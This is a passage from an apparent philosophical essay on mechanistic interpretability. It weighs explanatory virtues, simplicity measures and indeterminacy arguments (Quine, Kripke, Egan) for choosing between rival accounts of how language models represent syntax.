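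The theorem applies to networks of any size that meet its conditions, and a larger network has more room for an algorithm's variables. But it concerns unrestricted maps, so it has little bearing on studies that use linear maps and test them on new words. For those, we have to look at results from language models. The agreement circuit is encouraging, because one head in Pythia 1B accounts for most of the agreement behavior and the same few neurons are involved in several kinds of sentences. But a second head partly duplicates the first, and ties like the one between P and Q arise from this kind of duplication.

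The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network with six hidden units, but in a language model researchers can test only the explanations somebody has thought of. More computing power is unlikely to change that. So when one explanation passes every test, there may be others that would also have passed.

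## Which explanatory virtues can separate the rivals

Even careful intervention experiments can fail to rule out rival interpretations of a network. In 2023 and 2024, for example, two groups of researchers explained how the same small network handled an algebraic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs shared criteria for a good explanation. Without them, researchers have to suspend judgment or follow their own tastes.

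### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, as opposed to one that researchers merely happen to like. This puts them on the evidential reading of explanatory power. An explanation has to meet four conditions before they compare it with others. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain without gaps and make testable predictions. They then take virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These are the main ones:

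| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation gives a high probability to the data it was built on |
| Precision | It rules out much of what we might have observed |
| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise be separate |
| Fruitfulness | It gives a high probability to data nobody had when devising it |
| Simplicity | It posits few things, is short to state, or comes from a short program |
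| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because a goddess misses her daughter, and we could replace either character without changing what the myth predicts. We can't do this with the tilt of the Earth's axis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

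$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is its accuracy and $k(E)$ its complexity.

By these standards, a complete record of a network's calculations is accurate and precise but not a good explanation. It is enormous, it treats every input separately, and we could usually change one weight slightly without affecting the result.

### Accuracy on new kinds of input

A grammar gains more support from accounting for a new kind of sentence than from accounting for more of the same kind. Suppose a linguist has analyzed "persuade" and "expect" using only active sentences. If the analysis also gets the passive versions right, it has passed a test that it could easily have failed.

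The equivalent for a network is to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when language models would answer correctly. One of their methods checks whether a model's key causal variables are present for a given input, and another uses the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

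We could apply the same idea to subject-verb agreement. Suppose a variable N holds the subject's number, and an unusual subject leaves N with a value neither clearly singular nor clearly plural. We should then expect the network to make more mistakes with the verb. An interpretation is more useful if we can use it to predict such mistakes, and not only to explain how the network gets the verb right.

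Tests like these rule out lists of memorized cases and maps that work only for the words used to train them. They are less effective against systematic rivals, such as the two probe matrices that gave different trees for "dogs chase cats". Huang and colleagues compared causal variables with other features, not with rival causal variables, so their results don't help here.

### Predicting interventions

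Grammarians can change a sentence, but they can't change one part of a speaker's state and leave the rest alone. Studies of people with language disabilities come closest, though an injury rarely affects only the part a linguist is interested in. Network researchers can make more targeted changes, so they have their clearest advantage on this virtue.

How much an explanatory virtue helps depends on why the rivals are tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of a tie. If researchers allow too many kinds of explanation, several will fit by luck, and the remedy is to allow fewer. But if a network contains two mechanisms that can each produce the behavior alone, the remedy is to intervene on the network in more ways.

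Adding tests can reduce the number of interpretations that explain every result perfectly, but can't increase it. If only three interpretations have passed 100 tests without error, the next test may eliminate some of them, but it can't add a fourth. For the same reason, a researcher can't make an interpretation more secure by leaving out awkward interventions.

Interventions can eliminate rivals that assign the same role to different parts of the network, such as C and C*. But some rivals predict the same result for every intervention on the states they describe, so we need another way to choose between them.

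### How to measure simplicity

We have to decide what to count before we can use simplicity to break such ties. For example, sparse autoencoders describe each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose one description uses three features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses four from a dictionary of a thousand. The first uses fewer features but needs more bits to name them. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of a thousand takes about 10, so the first description needs about 60 bits and the second about 40.

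According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching from the number of active features to description length solved several problems with these tools, such as needless feature splitting and the lack of a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

Simplicity is also harder to judge for networks, because an interpretation of a network consists of an algorithm and an alignment map, and either can be simple. A grammar usually comes without such a map. The nearest equivalent is an account of how its rules correspond to the parser's operations, and linguists disagreed about how close that correspondence should be.

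We can't avoid the question by asking only for a faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's own. But an interpretation in terms of subjects and clauses doesn't give any activations until somebody maps those terms to activations.

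### A simple algorithm or a simple map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give two rivals small enough to check by hand. The task is to say whether the same relation holds in two pairs of pictures. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the pictures within each pair match. The answer is also yes if the pictures match in neither pair.

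The pairwise algorithm computes whether the first pair of pictures matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then answers yes if P and Q are equal. The one-step algorithm also computes P but does not use it. It computes the answer, R, from all four pictures at once and copies R to the output.

Now imagine a network with one unit for P and one for R. The one-step algorithm fits it with the simplest possible map, which reads each unit as it stands. But we can also find the pairwise algorithm in this network, by defining Q as 1 whenever P and R are equal:

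| First pair | Second pair | P | R | Q, worked out from P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches | Doesn't match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't match | Matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q is correct in every row, though no unit stores it. This map is more complicated than the other, since no weighted sum of P and R gives Q.

Changing the units doesn't help us choose between the two algorithms. Suppose we switch P from 1 to 0 and leave R alone. The one-step algorithm predicts that the output will stay the same, because the output copies R. The pairwise algorithm predicts this too, because Q depends on P and also switches, so P and Q are equal afterwards if they were equal before. We can translate between the two descriptions in both directions, so they give the same predictions for every change to these two units.

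Whether simplicity can decide depends on how we measure it. If we count how often each interpretation compares two values, the rivals tie at four. The pairwise algorithm makes three comparisons and its map makes one, while the one-step algorithm makes one for P and three for R, and its map makes none. If we instead write every step as a table of inputs and outputs and count the lines, the pairwise interpretation is simpler, with 16 lines against 22. Each comparison takes four lines, computing R from four pictures takes 16, and copying R takes two.

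We could also ignore the algorithms and look only at the mappings. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* proposes something close to this, ranking rival interpretations of a physical system by the length of the shortest program that produces each mapping.

| What we count | Pairwise algorithm + its map | One-step algorithm + its map | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3 + 1 | 4 + 0 | Neither |
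| Lines of tables | 12 + 4 | 22 + 0 | Pairwise |
| Comparisons in the map only | 1 | 0 | One-step |

So three reasonable measures give three different results. The same problem arose with the English auxiliary, whose rule was short in a notation with parentheses and long in one with rings.

Being hard to vary seems to favor the pairwise algorithm only if we want to explain just the network's answers. In that case, deleting P from the one-step algorithm makes it shorter without making it less accurate, while the pairwise algorithm can't do without P. If we also want to explain the activity of the two units, both interpretations need P, and the advantage disappears. The framework doesn't determine which of these we should explain.

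Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question how to define simplicity for networks. They see promise in Compact Proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain amount. Better explanations guarantee higher accuracy with a proof that takes less computation to check. The proof has to deal with the network's actual weights, so moving complexity from the algorithm to the map shouldn't make it disappear. But when they wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

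### What triviality does and doesn't show

Geiger and colleagues say that a network with only P and R does run the pairwise algorithm, in a minimal sense. They also accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues that, with unrestricted maps, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it.

This is a smaller concession than it sounds. They start from the view that a causal explanation should show what would happen if things were different and how we could control the result. Even a very contrived map does this for the network as it stands, and it lets us change one variable without disturbing the others. In their view, the theorem shows that implementation is easy to achieve, but not that every implementation is a good explanation.

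If we only wanted to understand one fixed behavior of one network at one time, they think it would be hard to ask for more. But we usually observe a small sample of what a network can do and want to know about the rest. We may also want to know how further training will change the network. And a task like "use English grammar" has no complete list of cases.

We can use these aims to separate the two rivals. Suppose we retrain the network to treat an up arrow and a down arrow as matching, using only examples in which the first pair matches. If the network has a working part for Q, its answer should also change from yes to no in examples in which the first pair doesn't match. If it stores a separate answer for every combination of pictures, nothing makes the retraining affect those examples.

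The retraining might also show that the unit for R gets its answer by first comparing the second pair. In that case, the network had a part for Q all along, and we would have found it by looking earlier in the calculation.

Geiger and colleagues looked for the pairwise algorithm in a real network trained on this task. They report that they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units, but succeeded after rotating the space of activations. A rotation is a linear map, so in this case they could have both a simple algorithm and a fairly simple map.

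A linear map may not always be enough. Small networks trained to repeat sequences have used a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence, and a linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. They treat the preference for linear maps as a reasonable bet and expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

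They also suggest that contrived maps are hard to find in practice. This is only partly reassuring, since Sutter and colleagues found perfect maps for untrained models. A better argument against such maps is that they fail on unfamiliar names.

### Unification across constructions and languages

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes two accounts of what it means for an explanation to unify. According to the philosopher Michael Friedman, an explanation unifies when it relies on a generalization that covers many situations. According to Philip Kitcher, it unifies when it uses a pattern of argument that works for many phenomena. In linguistics, a principle that holds in every language unifies in Friedman's sense, and a single way of deriving questions, relative clauses and clefts unifies in Kitcher's.

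*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) applies unification to properties that word meanings share across languages. One of them is convexity. If speakers call two shades "blue", they normally call the shades in between "blue" too. Linguists have explained convexity both by how easy such meanings are to learn and by how efficient they are for communication. Unification favors a framework that explains many universals with few special assumptions over a separate explanation for each. But if learnability and communicative efficiency both explain many universals, unification may not favor either, and the paper suggests that simplicity could help.

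In a network, we can often treat unification as a prediction. Boguraev and colleagues asked whether seven English constructions with fillers and gaps share a mechanism. In an idealized version of their experiment, either all seven constructions respond to the same kind of swap, because they share one mechanism, or each has its own mechanism and an independent 50% chance of responding. If we also give the shared mechanism a 50% chance of responding at all, the probability that all seven respond is

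$$\tfrac{1}{2} \text{ if they share it, and } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{128} \text{ if they don't.}$$

If all seven respond, the result is 64 times as probable on the unified explanation. The unified explanation predicts the data better, so we can prefer it without valuing unity for its own sake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this kind of success by comparing the joint probability an explanation gives several observations with the probability it would give them separately. They find that research on circuits does poorly on this measure because most studies focus on one circuit at a time.

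The actual results fell between full transfer and none. Relative clauses, for example, transferred poorly, which is a reason not to assume unity in advance. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* notes that generalizations depend on background conditions, and that explanations become less unified when those conditions are unstable. A direction that carries the filler in one construction may do something else in another.

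Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, objects more broadly to the search for one elegant theory. He argues that language breaks down into very different problems, and that evolution is "a scruffy tinkerer". He sees the same taste for uniformity in Chomsky's followers and in language model enthusiasts. Training may also leave a network with a collection of separate solutions, although it differs from evolution.

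Unification can rule out an interpretation that posits separate mechanisms where the network has a shared one. It can't distinguish between two theories that unify the same constructions, such as the rival accounts of how "who" connects to the verb.

### Fit with how the structure was learned

Chomsky's evaluation measure was a hypothesis about how children learn. Linguists can't test it by raising a child on an invented language, but researchers can run that kind of experiment on as many neural networks as they can afford to train.

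*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes an experiment on syllables that used Optimality Theory, in which a grammar is a ranking of constraints that words may violate. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that fit the theory, so that it learned which kinds of language were likely. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had seen.

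This suggests a way to test rival interpretations. We could train two networks, each to expect the structures that one of the interpretations describes, and compare both with the network we are studying. If only one of them learns in a similar order and makes similar mistakes, that is evidence for the corresponding interpretation, though only indirect, because networks can learn at similar rates for different reasons. McCoy's results show that a network can acquire such expectations, but not whether ordinary language models have them. He suggests that they might, because of either their design or the computer code in their training data.

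The network in the experiment could eventually learn languages that the theory counts as impossible, though it needed far more data. This could mean that the theory is wrong about the network, but McCoy also considers treating the theory as a more abstract description in which "very hard to learn" becomes "impossible". On that view, the two accounts aren't rivals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly says that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of abstraction, so it compares interpretations only after fixing the set of variables.

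Simplicity counts as evidence only if training favors short algorithms, and research on learning also gives some reason to think it does. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both generalize as if they preferred compact descriptions. Networks also seem to begin generalizing when they replace memorized answers with more systematic methods. These findings help rule out much longer rivals, such as a list of memorized sentences, but they help less when which algorithm is shorter depends on the notation, as it did for the pairwise and one-step algorithms.

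### What each field can do to its object

The same virtue can be easy to test in one field and nearly impossible to test in the other:

| | Grammarians | Network researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Observing internal states | Indirectly, for example with brain scans | Completely |
| Changing a state | Hardly ever, and never precisely | At any layer and word position |
| Repeating the learning | No, but they can study how children learn | Yes, with other data or other starting weights |
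| Using evidence from another language | Yes, if all speakers share a capacity for language | Yes, if the same network handles both languages |
| Finding candidate structures | By studying sentences and comparing languages | Usually by borrowing them from grammarians |

Grammarians have less access to a speaker's internal states than researchers have to a network's. But if all children start with the same capacity for language, grammarians can use evidence from Japanese to test a grammar of English. We can't extend this argument to a language model without a reason to think that it shares that capacity.

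Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect the mechanisms inside them to match ours. Different systems can solve the same task in different ways. Sharks, for example, use electric fields to find prey, while dolphins use echoes. So the grammar that best explains English speakers may not be the best interpretation of a network that produces perfect English.

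Buder-Gröndahl notes in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that many studies interpret networks' states using familiar formalisms, such as phrase structures and dependency graphs. If we compare only constituency trees with dependency trees, one of them will probably score higher, even if the network uses neither. We can use explanatory virtues to rank the candidates we have, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them is good.

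The winner's absolute performance can give us some warning that the right interpretation is not among the rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much error remains with the best explanation allowed. If a dependency tree predicts 60% of interventions correctly and a constituency tree 50%, the dependency tree is the better explanation, but its 40% error may be a reason to look for a third structure. Network researchers are well placed to look for one, because they can test structures that no linguist would propose for a human language.

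### Who decides how much each virtue counts

Two careful researchers can agree about every score and still choose different interpretations, because one may accept a few more errors in return for a much simpler algorithm while the other may not. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that the choice among equally well-supported hypotheses "must to some extent be arbitrary". He thought simplicity and fruitfulness were relevant, but that nobody could define either completely objectively.

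Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the researcher's goals influence how much weight each virtue gets. This is sensible if the goal is practical. People can keep track of only a few interacting parts, so somebody who has to repair a model may prefer a rough explanation they can follow to an accurate one that is too complex for them.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that most things have several explanations. Describing a system's beliefs and desires, for instance, can have virtues that describing its algorithm lacks. Different goals may likewise justify using both C and C*, but the two can't both be true, because they contradict each other about which words the network groups together.

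Even a researcher who cares only about truth has to decide how much weight to give each explanatory virtue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats virtues as limits on which explanations we consider, or as prior probabilities, meaning how likely we think each explanation is before we see the data. It acknowledges that researchers could set these to favor the explanation they prefer. It proposes requiring them to report their choices so that readers can recognize these as assumptions.

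A more hopeful reply is that good evidence makes the weights given to explanatory virtues matter less. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that scientific controversies come from different, legitimate estimates of how complex the hypotheses are. As evidence accumulates, the hypotheses have to accommodate more of it, and the difference in complexity becomes harder to dispute. On this view, scientists mostly reach agreement without first settling on a definition of simplicity.

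We can see how this works with prior probabilities. Suppose Ann prefers simple maps and thinks interpretation J is 1,024 times as likely as K, while Ben prefers simple algorithms and thinks K is 16 times as likely as J. They run 20 independent tests, and each result is twice as probable if K is correct. Together the results favor K by

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ to } 1.$$

Ann now thinks K is 1,024 times as likely as J, and Ben is more confident than before. They still weigh simplicity differently, but that difference no longer affects which interpretation they choose.

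This depends on finding tests for which J and K predict different results. For the pairwise and one-step algorithms, Ann and Ben could not decide between J and K by changing the units for P and R, however many times they tried, because every result would be equally probable on both interpretations. They would have to retrain the network or examine a different part of it.

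## If rivals remain tied, is there a fact left to find?

Ann and Ben changed the units for P and R but could not tell from the results whether the network ran the pairwise or the one-step algorithm. They could still retrain the network. Suppose that retraining it, and every other experiment anyone could run, gave results that both interpretations predict. One interpretation might still be correct, although nobody would ever find out which, or there might be no fact about which one is correct.

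The argument that nothing is left has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only total explanatory value could make an interpretation correct.
2. Some rival interpretations tie on total explanatory value, whatever evidence comes in.
3. So no fact makes one of those rivals correct and the other incorrect.

Rival interpretations contradict each other, so they can't both be correct. If only explanatory value could make one of them correct, and they are exactly equal in it, then nothing favors one over the other and the correct interpretation is indeterminate. This argument fails if a future experiment would break the tie, or if something besides explanatory value makes one of the rivals correct. In either case the interpretation is only underdetermined, meaning that there is a fact about which rival is correct but the explanatory comparison so far doesn't settle it.

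### Two translations of one language

Quine's best-known argument for indeterminacy is about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist learning an unknown language from scratch. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts still attached to it, so "gavagai" might mean "attached rabbit part" instead.

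The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favor "rabbit", since the ear and the foot are different parts. But the linguist has to ask the question in the speaker's language, and so must already have translated some expression as "is the same as". A rival translation of that expression makes the answer fit again:

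| | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | Rabbit | Attached rabbit part |
| The expression for sameness | Is the same as | Belongs to the same animal as |
| The question about the ear and the foot | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? |
| True answer | Yes | Yes |

In the twisted theory of names, where "Asa" referred to Asa's best friend, a change in one place likewise made up for a change in another. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, with no fact to make one of them right.

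Chomsky replied in the late 1960s that this is normal in science. Theories in physics also go beyond the evidence for them, and nobody infers that there are no facts about physics. Quine accepted that physics is underdetermined but thought translation was worse off. He believed that even if we knew every physical fact, including every fact about the speaker's brain, we would still be free to choose either translation.

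Researchers who study a network come much closer than any linguist to having all the relevant facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers connects the interpretation of AI systems to a project from the 1970s called radical interpretation. Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. Lewis said this was not a "real-life task", because nobody has that much information about anyone. For a network, however, we have the weights, the activations and the training history.

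Chalmers wants to use this information to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs and goals. One entry for a chess program might be that its goal is to win, and another that it gives a certain queen move an 80% chance of winning. He is interested in attitudes like belief rather than syntax, but a similar log could list the syntactic structure a network assigns to each sentence. If Quine is right, two logs could fit the same network perfectly and conflict on almost every line.

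Having all the facts doesn't refute Quine, since he claimed that more than one interpretation would still fit them. But it is then fair to ask for an example. His own examples are mostly about what words refer to, and, like the twisted theory, they are harder to construct for syntax. Indeterminacy in syntax would require two trees that group the words differently, and changes elsewhere that cancel out every consequence of that difference.

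### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke found a related argument in Wittgenstein's work. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

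Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. So what makes 125, and not 5, the answer that agrees with what you meant?

If you reply that you are disposed to say 125, the skeptic will ask how you know that this is a disposition to add, since a disposition may itself extend to new cases in more than one way. Kripke's own solution was that other people correct us, and an answer is right if it survives their corrections. Barman and colleagues point out that this helps a language model less, because a benchmark is only a fixed record of past judgments.

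We can ask a network for 68 plus 57 and rule out this version of quus. We can't rule out every version by testing sums, since another might first differ from addition at a trillion. Some networks do behave a little like quus. Barman and colleagues found that small models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They examined six ways of giving models a helpful bias. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

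Suppose a network adds short numbers correctly but makes mistakes on long ones. It may be doing addition, with some limitation that gets in the way when the numbers are long, or it may be computing a different function that matches addition up to a certain length. The same choice comes up in grammar. Suppose a network makes verbs agree with their subjects across one, two or three embedded clauses, but not across four. It may have a rule for any number of clauses and too little memory to apply it past three, or it may have a rule that stops at three. Both descriptions fit all of the network's outputs, including the mistakes.

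Intervening on the network's internal states can distinguish the two descriptions even though they fit its outputs equally well. Suppose the signal for the subject's number gets weaker with every clause. If we restore it to full strength and the network then gets the verb right across ten clauses, it evidently had the machinery for long sentences and lacked only the signal. If we instead find separate components for one, two and three clauses, there is nothing to restore at the fourth.

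The skeptic can still ask why the failure at four clauses counts as a mistake and not just something the network does. Answering that requires a standard for what the network is supposed to do, which the states and weights don't provide by themselves. In 1986 Chomsky answered Kripke's argument much as he answered Quine's, by appealing to the best theory of the speaker.

### How long can a tie last?

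Neither Quine nor Kripke gives two interpretations of a real network that would stay tied whatever evidence came in. A better experiment can break a tie, as it did for the network with two identical units. Nobody has shown that two conflicting accounts of a language model's syntax would survive every possible test, and showing this would probably require a mathematical proof that the two always make the same predictions.

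Such a proof would raise a different problem, because two interpretations that agree about the effect of every input, every edit and every round of retraining may not be rivals. Johnson's definition would make them notational variants, since they have the same empirical consequences. That is doubtful for "rabbit" and "rabbit part", which seem to be about different things even if no test can separate them. It is more plausible for trees. When we say that a network groups "chase" with "cats", we mean that it computes something for the pair or uses the pair as a unit. If C and C* had the same implications for what the network computes or uses, it would be unclear how they differed in substance.

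A determined supporter can prolong a tie by making excuses for an interpretation. Suppose we change the second number at "cats" so that C predicts a new grouping, but the output stays the same. The supporter of C can say that later layers ignore the grouping in sentences of this kind, which is the same move as retranslating "is the same as". But we can examine the later layers too, and each excuse makes the interpretation longer and easier to vary, so a tie that depends on such excuses is no longer a tie in total explanatory value.

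A tie could also last in a more realistic way. Suppose we make 1,000 edits. C correctly predicts the effects of 700, and C* correctly predicts the effects of a partly different 700. Both are equally simple, and further edits give the same proportions. This tie may well be permanent, but it comes from the network fitting each tree about equally well, not from our ignorance of the network. Asking which tree it really has would be like asking whether a color halfway between blue and green is really blue.

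The claim that rival interpretations could stay tied permanently is most believable when neither is quite right. In that case, no fact favors one over the other, but this is less alarming because we could still describe exactly how the network responds to each edit.

### What training selected a state to do

The argument also fails if something other than explanatory value makes an interpretation correct. Philosophers of mind have proposed several candidates, including the information a state carries, how the rest of the system uses it, and the history that explains why the system has it.

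In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that BERT, after training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding thinks we can't say whether this is true without an account of what it means for activations to represent a part of speech. Her three criteria for representation closely match Millière and Buckner's conditions of information, use and the possibility of error.

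We can then test the researcher's suggestion by changing the state at "waltzes" so that later layers treat the word as a noun, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If BERT now accepts the sentence, we have good reason to think the mistake was about the part of speech. Harding uses probes to test whether the activations carry the information, and similar interventions to test for use and misrepresentation.

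The information a state carries does very little to separate rival interpretations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Suppose every sentence produces a different state, and two parsers assign each sentence a tree, one of the kind C gives and the other of the kind C* gives. The state identifies the sentence, so we can be certain of both parsers' outputs, and the state carries information about both.

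How later layers use a state can narrow the choice, because they may respond to one grouping and not the other. The possibility of error is more controversial. Harding includes it because we want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Even if we include it, we need to know what the correct state would have been before we can call a state wrong.

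Training history might determine which of the tied interpretations is correct. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) start from a theory of biological function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, not by making a thumping sound. Similarly, a neuron in the visual system has the function of detecting edges if evolution favored it for doing so. When it fires at an edge that isn't there, as in some optical illusions, it misrepresents the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give a network's states functions, since it strengthens some states because of what they track.

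It is difficult to show that language models can refer to things in the world, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. This is less of an obstacle for syntax. If a state survived training because it tracked the subject and so made the right verb form more probable, it has the function of tracking the subject. If it responds to "cabinet" rather than "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", it has made an error, whatever description a researcher finds convenient.

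Their best example involves a choice between two descriptions. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. We can describe its states in terms of color, as Chalmers does when he discusses a black tile on the square e4. We can also describe them in terms of ownership, as Nanda and colleagues did in 2023 when they found directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other:

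| Tile on e4 | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Yours |
| White | Yours | Mine |

A direction that tracks "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next. When researchers flipped a tile from "yours" to "mine" along this direction, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Training also favors tracking ownership, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once we know which tiles belong to whom. The whole state also carries information about color, but both the way the network uses this direction and the way it was trained support describing the direction as ownership.

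We can't use a network's training history to distinguish between properties that always occurred together during training. If every subject in the training text had been the first noun in its clause, training would have favored a state for tracking subjects and a state for tracking first nouns equally. Ordinary English has enough exceptions to separate these two. But if C and C* made the same contribution to predicting every word in the training text, the history wouldn't favor either one, just as the outputs don't.

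Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such gaps should trouble us. They think the demand for perfectly determinate content comes from metaphysics and is misguided in a scientific theory. That seems right if we want to know whether a network's states are connected to the world at all, but it is less satisfying if we want to know which of two trees a network builds, because the gap leaves that question unanswered.

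Chalmers expects theories of content to combine information with use, because use alone often leaves content indeterminate. One of his examples may illustrate this indeterminacy. Researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model mostly answered accordingly, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A thought log could record the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, or only a narrower disposition to complete sentences that begin with the tower's name. The narrower entry fits the behavior better but is harder to read.

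### Content as a gloss

Another response is to accept that no fact settles what a state represents, but deny that science needs one. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* divides an explanation of a mental ability into two parts. The first, the theory proper, describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps and structures involved, and the facts about the environment that make the computation useful. The second is a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the question we started with.

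Her main example is a mechanism in early vision that measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. It would compute the same function if it were part of the ear. We say it represents edges because we want to explain how animals see objects, and sharp changes in brightness often occur at the edges of objects.

Egan then imagines another planet, where light behaves differently and the same mechanism responds to shadows. An editor wants a textbook that will sell on both planets, so the author has to write that the mechanism represents "edgedows". This is just as accurate as "edges", but readers on Earth find the book harder to use and sales fall. Egan thinks the word "edges" helped present the theory to these readers but did not give them a deeper fact about content.

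A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies and usually food. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan matches "fly" to studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" to studying its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to studying how the mechanism works. We could treat the agreement circuit in Pythia the same way. "The subject's number" is a useful label for comparing the model with English speakers, while somebody repairing the model might prefer "whatever makes the next verb plural".

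A reader of the precis objected that we can't pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system. Egan replied that scientists do use meaning to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their explanation needn't refer to it. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* disagrees, taking content to be a real part of the explanation in at least some areas of neuroscience.

For syntax trees, the more important question is where the gloss ends. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan describes her position as realism about vehicles, the physical structures that carry content, combined with pragmatism about the content itself. The disagreement between C and C* is mostly about vehicles, because it concerns which words the network combines first and would remain if we deleted every grammatical label. The same is true of the pairwise and one-step algorithms. So Egan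 can let pragmatic considerations decide whether we call something a subject, but by her own standards the grouping belongs to the theory proper.

This matters because the theory proper may have ties of its own. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that the mathematical descriptions Egan relies on don't satisfy widely accepted requirements for a theory of content. Shagrir warns in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that if we need a state's meaning to decide which computation a system performs, and the meaning is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss as well. Somebody who prefers the pairwise algorithm because it suits their account of the task has arguably made the theory depend on the gloss.

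### Is a noun phrase something we represent?

Linguists and philosophers also disagree about what a mental noun phrase is. Georges Rey's *Representation of Language* (2020), which Adger discusses at length, defends a kind of realism in which speakers have real internal representations of noun phrases, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and so on. But Rey doesn't think noun phrases themselves exist. We can have representations of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist, and scientists can study how the visual system represents colors whether or not objects really have them.

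Rey argues that phonemes, which nobody can find in the sound wave, need not be in the brain either. People have ghosts "in the mind" in the sense that they think about them, but it doesn't follow that there are ghosts in anybody's brain.

Adger answers that speakers don't think about noun phrases the way they think about ghosts. Somebody who says "Lilly jumped" is thinking about Lilly. Their brain takes on a certain configuration, which contains what linguists call a tense node but isn't about it, much as water contains hydrogen but isn't about hydrogen. A linguist's diagram represents the structure, but the structure itself doesn't represent anything.

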